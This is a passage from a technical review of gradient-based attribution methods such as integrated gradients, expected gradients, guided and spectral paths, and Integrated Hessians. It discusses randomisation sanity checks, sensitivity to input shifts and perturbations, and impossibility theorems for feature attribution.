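| Path | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
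|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path took 1.21 seconds per image, about 16% longer than the 1.05 seconds for integrated gradients. This is a small increase, but much of the spectral path's advantage over the straight path depends on using a black reference. In a separate test with 500 ImageNet images on ResNet18, the spectral path scored 0.345 and the straight path 0.156 with a black reference. With a blurred reference, the scores were 0.314 and 0.304. With the average colour as the reference, the guided path (0.332) did slightly better than the spectral path (0.325).

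Going from coarse to fine does not by itself explain the improvement either. A coarse-to-fine path based on the cosine patterns used in image compression averaged 0.273 over the nine settings, compared with 0.288 for integrated gradients and 0.405 for the spectral path. Kim and colleagues conclude that adapting the patterns to each image matters.

### Paths through realistic images

Other methods use a generative model to keep the path near realistic images. A *variational autoencoder* has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called its code, and a decoder network, which turns a code back into an image. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (2020) moves in a straight line between the codes of the reference and the photograph, decoding an image at each step. Zaher and colleagues instead look for the path between the two codes along which the decoded images change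 the least in total. They also train the classifier they explain on the autoencoder's reconstructions rather than on the original photographs.

The networks in the spectral study had no such training. In its nine settings, the straight path between codes beat integrated gradients three times and the path of Zaher and colleagues twice, never by more than about 0.01. Either unrealistic images are not the main source of the noise, or the autoencoder was not accurate enough to remove it.

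The guided path needs this kind of correction more than the straight one because it changes pixels separately, while neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together. Zaher and colleagues warn that it could pass through *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to fool a network. Kim and colleagues, who also developed the spectral path, therefore apply the guided rule to the code. At each step, their program decodes an image, computes the gradient with respect to each number in the code, and changes the numbers with the smallest gradients. Changing one number alters many pixels together, in a way the decoder learned from real images. Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier path methods.

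The proof that the path stays among realistic images assumes a perfect autoencoder. A real autoencoder loses detail, so the last step jumps from a decoded image to the original photograph, and the method computes the attribution for all the missing detail from the gradient at a single image. A black reference is also not a realistic photograph, regardless of the path taken from it.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) uses a path through the genotypes of real people in the dataset. It avoids generative models because their quality limits the result.

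### References from the photograph's own neighbourhood

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) find that expected gradients is also noisy, often giving too much credit to irrelevant background. They propose using references that the network treats similarly to the photograph. To choose these references, they run the network on the training images and cluster its logits into nine groups for VGG16 and seven for ResNet-34. They then divide each group into smaller clusters and use the image nearest each centre as a reference, weighted by the cluster's size.

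The comparison covered ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 20 references and one random position on each path. The insertion score rose from 0.443 for expected gradients to 0.487 on VGG16, and from 0.526 to 0.547 on ResNet-34. The deletion score, where lower is better, barely changed, falling from 0.180 to 0.175 on VGG16 and from 0.259 to 0.257 on ResNet-34, where the plain gradient scored better, at 0.175. These scores support the choice of references, but the complaint about the background is based on example maps.

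Yang and colleagues justify nearby references by arguing that relative attributions should match the coefficients of the linear piece on which the photograph lies. Taken literally, this would require a reference on the same piece, where integrated gradients equals the local gradient multiplied by the change from reference to photograph, so saturation would return. Their groups are too broad to cause this, since they average more than 100 ImageNet classes each.

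The remedy could also hide a fault in the network. If a network recognises huskies by snow, the references for a husky may well be snowy too, and the snow will then receive little credit. We need to know whether the network uses the background before we can say that expected gradients gives it too much credit.

### Does a cleaner map describe the network better?

A path that avoids large gradients produces a quieter map whether or not those gradients are noise. In the example f = x₁ + x₁x₂, the guided path assigns x₂ no attribution, even though setting x₂ to zero at the input halves the output. This happens because the path changes x₂ while x₁ is still zero, when x₂ has no effect. The same could happen to a background that affects a network's output only once the object is visible.

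A natural-looking map is not evidence of accuracy either. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) found on five image collections that attributions tend to look more natural to people the more closely they follow the directions in which realistic images vary. A method built around realistic images could therefore produce more natural-looking maps without being more accurate.

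Kapishnikov and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on human judgement. They add up the attributions along a closed route from a photograph through two random points and back. Every route has a reverse that cancels it, so they argue that each pixel's true total is zero. Over 10,000 routes, the guided path's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than integrated gradients'. But a method designed to keep attributions small has an advantage in this test, because shrinking them all reduces the error.

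The reveal scores are better evidence because they measure the network's response to the pixels a map selects. For the spectral path, Kim and colleagues add a removal test that fills the gaps without revealing their shape. On InceptionV3, the spectral path scored 0.310, the guided path 0.256 and integrated gradients 0.213. On VGG16, however, the guided path scored slightly below integrated gradients. They also removed the top-ranked half of the pixels from CIFAR-10 images and retrained the network, which reduced its accuracy to about 30%, lower than with any other method they tried. But they say the mathematical argument for their path does not guarantee a faithful map.

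Together, these tests make it unlikely that the improvement is only cosmetic, at least for the spectral path. But they mainly measure how well a method ranks the most influential pixels first, and a map could do that well while leaving out a background that moderately affects the score. The tests therefore support the bright parts of a cleaner map more than the dark parts. Before concluding that the network ignores a dark area, a user should replace that area in the photograph in several ways and see whether the score changes.

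## Whether the map reflects the model: randomised weights and small input changes

An edge detector can outline a bird in a photograph without using a classifier, so an attribution map that shows the same outline could depend more on the photograph than on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random values and computing the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't be used to find out what the network learned.

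### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In *cascading randomisation*, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and moving towards the input, until no learned weights were left. This took 17 stages for Inception v3. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

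They compared each new map with the original in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed attributions and one of their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variation and pattern of small patches. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. When they compared random noise with integrated gradients maps of 50 photographs, all four measures averaged less than 0.005, so a value near zero means two maps are unrelated.

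The results for integrated gradients depended on the similarity measure. After several blocks of Inception v3 were given random weights, the map of a junco still showed the bird's shape, and it still resembled the original map by the rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the edge measure. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed clearly, while those from guided backpropagation hardly changed.

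In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Many values in the integrated gradients maps changed sign, but the digit remained visible. They warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

### Why the outline survives

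Randomising the weights scrambles the average gradient in integrated gradients, but not the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ that multiplies it. The following made-up example shows six pixels across a pen stroke, with a black reference.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, xᵢ − x′ᵢ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
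| Attribution, trained network | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient, random network | −1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −3 |
| Attribution, random network | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The absolute attributions rank the pixels in the same order for both networks, so their rank correlation is 1. But the gradients are very different, and two of the three nonzero attributions have changed sign.

Expected gradients has the same property. For a linear model, random weights produce a speckled picture of how the image differs from the average reference. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this method.

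An outline can also appear without multiplication by the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the gradient even if the filter is random.

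### The reply on signs and black pixels

An earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), compared only the absolute values of attributions. Two of the three inventors of integrated gradients had already replied to it in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They repeated the weight randomisation for a convolutional network on 50 MNIST images, and with signed attributions the rank correlation fell to zero.

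They also pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. With a black reference, these pixels get zero attribution from any network. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute values are unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

If two maps of absolute attributions are zero at the same pixels and unrelated elsewhere, their rank correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Two unrelated networks would therefore produce a correlation of nearly 1 on MNIST, where most pixels are zero.

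When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped sharply but levelled off at about 0.4. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied the same images by pairs of unrelated random vectors, and the products had an average correlation of 0.42. The network's learned weights therefore contributed almost nothing to the correlation that remained.

The reply shows that integrated gradients responds to the weights, but a map could still mislead someone looking at it, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work. Many published maps, including those that Sturmfels and colleagues made for Inception V4, show absolute values. This hides the attributions' signs, which random weights change the most. Rescaling each map to the same brightness range also hides changes in the attributions' sum. In the reply's examples, this sum approached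 zero as the weights became random, because the logit for the original class had collapsed.

When applied to integrated gradients, this test should therefore use signed attributions and leave out pixels that match the reference. If absolute values are unavoidable, the measured correlation should be compared with the one produced by multiplying the image by random numbers (about 0.42 for MNIST), not with zero.

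### What the test rewards

A method can get a low similarity score without explaining anything. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that SSIM is close to its minimum when two maps are statistically unrelated. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score on the weight-randomisation test. Gradients of ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which gives the plain gradient an advantage over smoother methods.

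Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on three ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images. The occlusion test replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but worse on the randomisation test. The two tests therefore can't both be measuring overall quality. The occlusion results don't prove that guided backpropagation is better, because they depend on what replaces the regions, as the comparison of references showed.

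The order of randomisation also matters. Starting from the output leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them. A correct map will therefore leave the grass dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of activations feed one neuron, and those in the first group are all five times as large as those in the second. With random weights, when the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's is larger only about 6% of the time.

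Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, retain even more. Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the output of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were still strongly correlated. If the output barely changes, a good explanation shouldn't change much either. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank methods that pass.

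Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight-randomisation test. One version randomises the weights starting from the input layer and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. This raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods, as expected if noise had been improving their results on the test. But the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only about a tenth of it.

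Their second version sorts the attributions into bins and calculates the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attributions in bin i, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. The score is the relative rise in entropy once all the weights are random. None of the ten attribution methods did best on all four combinations of network and dataset. This score avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but it ignores where the attributions are, so moving all the credit from the bird to the sky would leave the entropy unchanged if the map contained the same numbers.

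### When similar maps are correct

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one could both respond mainly to the digit, and correct maps for the two would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network before and after training, although it had failed the test on ordinary digit recognition.

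Yona and Greenfeld also pasted together pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of them. The maps highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but both objects when its weights were random. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this test. They did not test integrated gradients, but the design would suit it well, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is nonzero in both photographs and so can't by itself show which one determines the label.

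Sturmfels and colleagues built a version of MNIST on which a correct method should fail the randomisation test. They added noise across every image, with an intensity that encoded the class. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, but its expected gradients map looked the same as a random network's because the class information is spread over the image like noise. The example is deliberately artificial, and they acknowledge that people would normally run the test on unmodified data. Still, they ask how anyone can know in advance that the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to look different.

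The randomisation test is still used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to VGG16 by randomising the last three feed-forward layers, but only as a complementary check because Binder and colleagues criticised the test. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

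Recent results also confirm that the order of randomisation matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains how close together a network places two images. For the fourth layer, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.02 when layers were randomised from the output down, −0.18 when they were randomised from the input up, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomised. These numbers come from one pair of images, a bee and a fly, and from a different kind of explainer, but they show why a report of the test should state the order as well as the similarity measure.

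### Decoy MNIST

A map can also accurately reflect the network even if it looks wrong to a person. In *decoy MNIST*, the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the digit. Sturmfels and colleagues set the brightness to 255 × y/9 for the digit y, so the patch is black for a 0, dark grey for a 3 and white for a 9. Their network was more than 99% accurate.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared two maps for a digit image with a patch in the corner. The first, made by blurring the output of an edge detector, neatly outlined the digit. The second, made by expected gradients with training images as references, highlighted the patch. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on this shortcut. Most people would choose the first map by eye because they recognise digits by their shape, but that map was made without using the network. Integrated gradients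 with a black reference would miss the shortcut for the digit 0, because its patch is also black.

### Adding a constant to every image

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether attributions change when images are stored differently but the network's predictions stay the same. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. For a shift m, each bias b becomes b − w·m, where w is the neuron's weights. All later activations, the gradients and the predictions stay the same.

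A one-pixel example shows how the test works. Suppose the original network is f₁(x) = 2x + 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The second network receives u = x − 1, so black is −1 and white is 0, and computes f₂(u) = 2u + 3. A light grey pixel with x = 0.75 has u = −0.25, and both networks output 2.5.

| Reference | Attribution in the first network | Attribution in the second network |
|---|---|---|
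| The number 0 in both | 2 × (0.75 − 0) = 1.5 | 2 × (−0.25 − 0) = −0.5 |
| Black in both | 2 × (0.75 − 0) = 1.5 | 2 × (−0.25 − (−1)) = 1.5 |

The attribution changes sign with a fixed reference of 0 but stays at 1.5 if the reference shifts along with the data. Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST, where the maps for the original and shifted data differed with an all-zero reference and were identical with a black one. Gradient times input also changed, since it has an implicit reference of zero. Adding SmoothGrad did not help, because it averages the underlying method's maps over noisy copies of the input and so keeps that method's reference.

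Kindermans and colleagues treat the change as a failure of reliability, but completeness holds in every cell of the table. The number 0 means black in the first network and white in the second, so the two attributions compare the input with different reference images. The practical danger is that a user may not notice what 0 represents. Many image classifiers expect pixel values with the average colour subtracted, so an array of zeros is a uniform image of that colour, not a black one.

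They also added a chequered pattern instead of a single number. Every integrated gradients reference they tried failed, and the chequered boxes appeared in the maps. The black reference failed because it was still a uniform image, set to the lowest pixel value, while a black image in the new data would contain the pattern. If the user adds the same pattern m to the reference, the difference between image and reference is (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and the map can't change. The reference should therefore be prepared in exactly the same way as the image. Expected gradients does this automatically when its references are training images prepared the same way.

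A dishonest developer could choose a shift in the inputs to manipulate the attributions seen by a user who keeps a fixed reference. For gradient times input, shifting pixel i from xᵢ to xᵢ + mᵢ makes its attribution (xᵢ + mᵢ) × gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient. If gᵢ is not zero, the developer can give the pixel any attribution sᵢ by setting mᵢ = sᵢ/gᵢ − xᵢ. Kindermans and colleagues used this approach with a hand-drawn cat as the shift for a digit classifier.

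### Changes too small to see

The constant shift changes how every image is stored, but an attacker can also alter a single image and leave the network unchanged. Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017) that changes too small for a person to notice can alter the map while the prediction stays the same.

For integrated gradients, completeness limits what such an attack can do. If the output and the reference stay the same, so does the sum of the attributions, so the attack can only move attribution between pixels, though it can move all of it. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) and the reference is (0, 0), changing the input from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) leaves the output at 1.01 but moves the entire attribution from x₂ to x₁.

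| Method | Attributions at (1, 1.01) | Attributions at (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | 0, 1.01 | 1.01, 0 |
| Expected gradients, references (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 0.245, 0.265 | 0.265, 0.245 |
| Shapley value, reference (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.50 |

The model partly causes this instability, because its gradient jumps where x₁ = x₂. A tiny change in x₁ affects the output at (1.01, 1) but not at (1, 1.01), so the plain gradient should differ between the two points. But the Shapley value for the same model and reference barely changes. Integrated gradients reverses completely because its path from (0, 0) runs close to the jump along its whole length, just on one side for one input and just on the other side for the other.

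Averaging over references removes the reversal here because the new paths start well away from the line x₁ = x₂. The choice of references matters more than their number. A thousand uniform grey images would all have x₁ = x₂, so every path would run beside the jump and the reversal would remain.

More generally, averaging can't make an attack more effective than it is on a typical reference, because the change in the average map is at most the average of the changes in the separate maps, and smaller if those changes partly cancel. However, every path ends at the same image. A small change δ in the image moves the point at position α by αδ, so the paths move most near the image, where they are also closest together. Jumps in the gradient near the image therefore affect all the references in similar ways, and averaging over more references helps little.

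Experiments are needed to show how much of the instability in a convolutional network arises near the image. In the earlier finding from *SAM*, maps from a blurring method were much more stable on a robust version of a ResNet, which suggests that the network itself contributes. A user can measure the instability with GradientExplainer by explaining an image and several slightly altered copies with the same reference set and seed. Without a shared seed, the random draws alone would make the maps differ.

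## What attributions cannot tell about a nonlinear model: an impossibility theorem

An attribution can be exactly zero for a feature that strongly affects the output. For the model f(x) = sin(2πx), with reference 0 and input 1, the output is 0 at both points, so the attribution is 0 by completeness. But the slope at the input is 2π, or about 6.3, and raising x from 1 to 1.05 raises the output from 0 to 0.31.

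The attribution is zero because the output rises and falls by equal amounts along the path. The model −sin(2πx) also gets 0, although its output falls as x increases from 1. A model that ignores x gets 0 too, so nobody could use the attribution alone to tell these three models apart. Averaging over references doesn't necessarily help, since expected gradients also gives 0 for all three when the references are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

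GradientExplainer's individual samples contain a little more information than their average. With the reference 0, their standard deviation is about 4.4 for the two sine models and 0 for the model that ignores x. A large spread around an attribution of zero is therefore a sign that the model may still depend on x, but it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the input.

### The theorem as a hypothesis test

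In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that this problem affects every complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They treat reading an attribution map as a hypothesis test. A person who sees only the attributions uses a rule, possibly a random one, to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input.

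The rule's *sensitivity* is the lowest probability that it answers "rising" for any model whose output rises near the input. Its *specificity* is the lowest probability that it answers "falling" for any model whose output falls there. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rising" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. According to the theorem, no rule can do better:

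specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem also requires a sufficiently rich class of models, which Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy. Roughly, a model must be able to curve enough elsewhere to offset anything it does near the input. Two one-feature models, both with reference 0 and input 1, show why this matters. Each consists of straight segments between the listed points, so a small ReLU network can represent either one.

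| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 (the reference) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Output at 1 (the input) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope at the input | 5 | −5 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |

Any rule that uses only the attribution must output "rising" with the same probability p for A and B. It is therefore correct for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p.

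Having more features doesn't help, because if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, integrated gradients and SHAP both assign each feature the change in its own function. One feature's attribution then contains no information about another feature's function. With a reference set, the two models must have the same average output over the references and the same output at the input. This is possible as long as some references lie outside the neighbourhood.

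Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree with each other on both model A and model B, and neither reveals the slope. These models therefore don't support Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, which is that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and so disagreement among methods is unavoidable. The theorem doesn't cover Guided Integrated Gradients, which is not linear, but that method fails on the same pair because every path from the reference to the input gives the same attributions for a sum of one-feature functions.

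The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. It gives 5 for model A and −5 for model B, which answers the question correctly. But it can fail for larger changes, as in the earlier saturation example.

The theorem shows that no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing for every model in the class, but attributions may still be informative about some of them. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that in some cases an attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For the sine model, with the reference 0 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs half the time.

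### Completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, in general, no attribution map can be both complete and *weakly dependent* on the input. Weak dependence means that, within each linear region of a piecewise linear model such as a ReLU network, the map is the same for every input. We might expect this of an explanation of local behaviour, because the model is linear throughout the region.

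If the attributions are the same throughout a region, so is their sum, but the output usually changes from one input to the next, which violates completeness as defined so far. Srinivas and Fleuret use a looser definition, which only requires that f(x) − f(x′) can be calculated from the two inputs and their maps. In their proof, a linear function of D features has D weights and a bias, or D + 1 numbers, while a map has only D. Different linear functions must therefore share a map, so the map can't determine which output is right.

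The counting argument also requires the map to change continuously with the weights and bias, because a discontinuous rule could encode D + 1 numbers in D. This is a mild condition for any usable method. The conflict under the looser definition disappears if the network has no biases or if the input and the reference lie in the same linear region.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that jumps between regions, which a ReLU network cannot do. The following continuous function gives the same attributions as theirs:

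f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1).

When both features are above 1, this simplifies to 3x₁ + x₂, so the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

Integrated gradients ranks x₂ as the more important feature at first and x₁ later, although the local function is the same in every row. Srinivas and Fleuret call such results counter-intuitive, but the attributions correctly describe how the output grew from the reference. x₂ contributed more of that growth up to 1.5.

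Their alternative, *full-gradients*, lists the gradient for each feature together with a contribution from each bias. At (2, 2), gradient times input gives 6 and 2, and the two biases contribute −2 and 2, which add up to the model's output, 8. The gradient and the bias contributions stay the same throughout the region, so the representation satisfies both properties. This is possible only because it contains more numbers than there are features. Srinivas and Fleuret also combine these numbers into a single map for convolutional networks, and they acknowledge that this map has the same conflict as any other.

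### Losing the interaction

Two features *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Attributions can fail to show an interaction at all. For example, the features interact in the model x₁x₂ but not in (x₁² + x₂²)/2. With the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), both models output 1, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature.

Only x₁x₂ has an interaction, which matters if someone removes a feature. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers (x₁² + x₂²)/2 from 1 to 1/2, as a user might expect when x₁ is credited with half the output. The same change lowers x₁x₂ from 1 to 0, twice the credited amount.

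Both models have the gradient (α, α) at every point on the path, so even a program that saved all the gradients instead of averaging them couldn't tell the models apart. Changing the reference to (1, 0) separates them, with attributions of 0 and 1 for the product but 0 and 1/2 for the sum of squares. Comparing maps from several references can therefore reveal an interaction that doesn't show up with only one.

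### What Integrated Hessians adds

*Explaining Explanations* introduces *Integrated Hessians*, which measures interactions by applying integrated gradients to itself. The attribution of feature i is a function of the whole input, so integrated gradients can divide that attribution among the features as well. For two different features i and j, the result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

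The second derivative measures how quickly the slope for one feature changes with the other. Subtracting all a feature's interactions from its attribution leaves its own term, Γᵢᵢ. All the terms add up to f(x) − f(x′), with each interaction counted twice, as Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ.

For x₁x₂ with an all-zero reference, the attribution of x₁ is x₁x₂/2. Applying integrated gradients again, this time to x₁x₂/2, gives each feature 1/4 at (1, 1). The table compares the two earlier models with x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which outputs 1 when exactly one feature is 1 and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1.

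| Model at (1, 1) | Attributions | Interaction Γ₁₂ | Own terms Γ₁₁, Γ₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0, 0 | −1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the last row, ordinary attributions do not distinguish (1, 1) from the reference. Integrated Hessians shows that each feature raised the output and that their interaction cancelled the increase. *Explaining Explanations* demonstrates this with a small neural network. A feature's own term is not always its effect alone, however. For x₁x₂, the own terms are 1/4 each, although neither feature can change the output from the reference without the other.

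ReLU networks need an extra step because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Without retraining the network, the method replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βt)), where the constant β sets how closely the curve follows the ReLU. A smaller β makes the integral easier to approximate but makes the network being explained less like the original.

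The number of pairs is a bigger obstacle for images. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values and therefore about 22.7 billion pairs, which would need about 91 GB at 32 bits each. A user who only wants to know how one region interacts with the rest of the image can avoid computing every pair by differentiating the region's summed attribution, which takes roughly one more backward pass per sample. According to *Explaining Explanations*, larger models and inputs generally need more samples, but about 50 are enough for most problems and fewer than 300 for any.

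The paper's timing test went up to only 500 features, on a five-layer network with 128 units per layer. Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods with few features but scaled better. An approximation of the Shapley Interaction Index, which extends Shapley values to interactions, would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features. In simulations with ten features and 20 known interactions, Integrated Hessians identified the strongest interactions faster than most alternatives. The paper is inconsistent about whether Integrated Hessians beat the Shapley Interaction Index.

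Integrated Hessians does not solve the problem in the impossibility theorem. A model with one feature has no interactions, so the feature's own term equals its attribution, which is still 0 for sin(2πx).

### Are trained networks better behaved?

One reply to the theorem is that training may produce simpler functions than the model class allows. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and tested it on trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each dataset and 20 examples. The tasks were *recourse*, determining whether changing a feature in a given direction would improve the output, and identifying *spurious features*, determining whether the output responds to a feature that should not matter.

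The results are curves of sensitivity against the false positive rate, where guessing gives a diagonal line. The curves for integrated gradients and SHAP were often close to the diagonal. This is evidence that the theorem matters in practice, but no summary figures, such as the area under each curve, show how much better than guessing the methods did on average.

The reply is correct for models that are nearly linear between the reference and the input. Suppose a model has one feature, and its slope changes by at most L per unit along the path. Dividing the attribution by x − x′ gives the average slope, which can differ from the slope at the input by at most L|x − x′|/2. If the average slope is larger in magnitude than this limit and x is above x′, the sign of the attribution correctly shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the output. For sin(2πx), L is about 39.5,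 so the limit is about 19.7 when x and x′ are 1 apart, and an average slope of 0 doesn't determine the sign of the slope at the input.

Convolutional networks are often far from this condition. GoogLeNet's output usually flattened while the photograph was still dark, so most of the attribution came from very dark images and largely did not reflect how the network behaves at the original photograph. A reference closer to the photograph would reduce the difference between those images and the photograph, but could bring back saturation.

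Training may not determine the function very tightly either. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from electrocardiogram classifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds. All the networks performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper treats this as a sign of inconsistent explanations, citing implementation invariance. But that axiom applies only to networks with the same output for every input, and equally accurate networks can differ. The low correlation may therefore reflect real differences between the functions the networks learned.

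*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It contrasts this with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which assumes complex functions with many linear pieces. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features. For x₁x₂, a group containing both features would receive the whole output of 1, which avoids suggesting that each feature is responsible for a separate half.

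*The Attribution Impossibility*, a more recent preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of others. It also proves that ranking a collinear pair amounts to a coin flip. Neighbouring pixels are rarely exactly collinear, but they are often close to it. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over several models. This may give a more stable ranking, but the average describes the models as a group and cannot recover the local behaviour of any one of them.

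### Attributions as answers to their own question

A better defence of attributions is that they were never meant to describe local behaviour. In models A and B, the attribution of 1 correctly measures how much the feature's change from the reference raised the output. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions that define them, and that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct.

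This defence is sound, but it applies only to questions about the difference from the reference. A person who wants to change a decision needs to know what would happen if the current input changed. A negative attribution inside a lesion on a retinal photograph, for example, doesn't show that brightening the lesion would lower the score from its present value.

Attributions can also mislead someone who uses them to learn about the world rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose a camera records an object's brightness as x₁ = s + l, where s is the quantity to predict and l is the lighting. A second sensor measures the lighting alone, x₂ = l. If s and l are independent, x₂ is unrelated to the target, but the best model, f = x₁ −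 x₂, still uses it.

For s = 2 and l = 5, the inputs are x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 5, and the output is 2. With an all-zero reference, integrated gradients attributes 7 to x₁ and −5 to x₂. Both attributions describe the model correctly, since it subtracts the lighting, but it would be wrong to conclude from the −5 that bright lighting is evidence of a low s.

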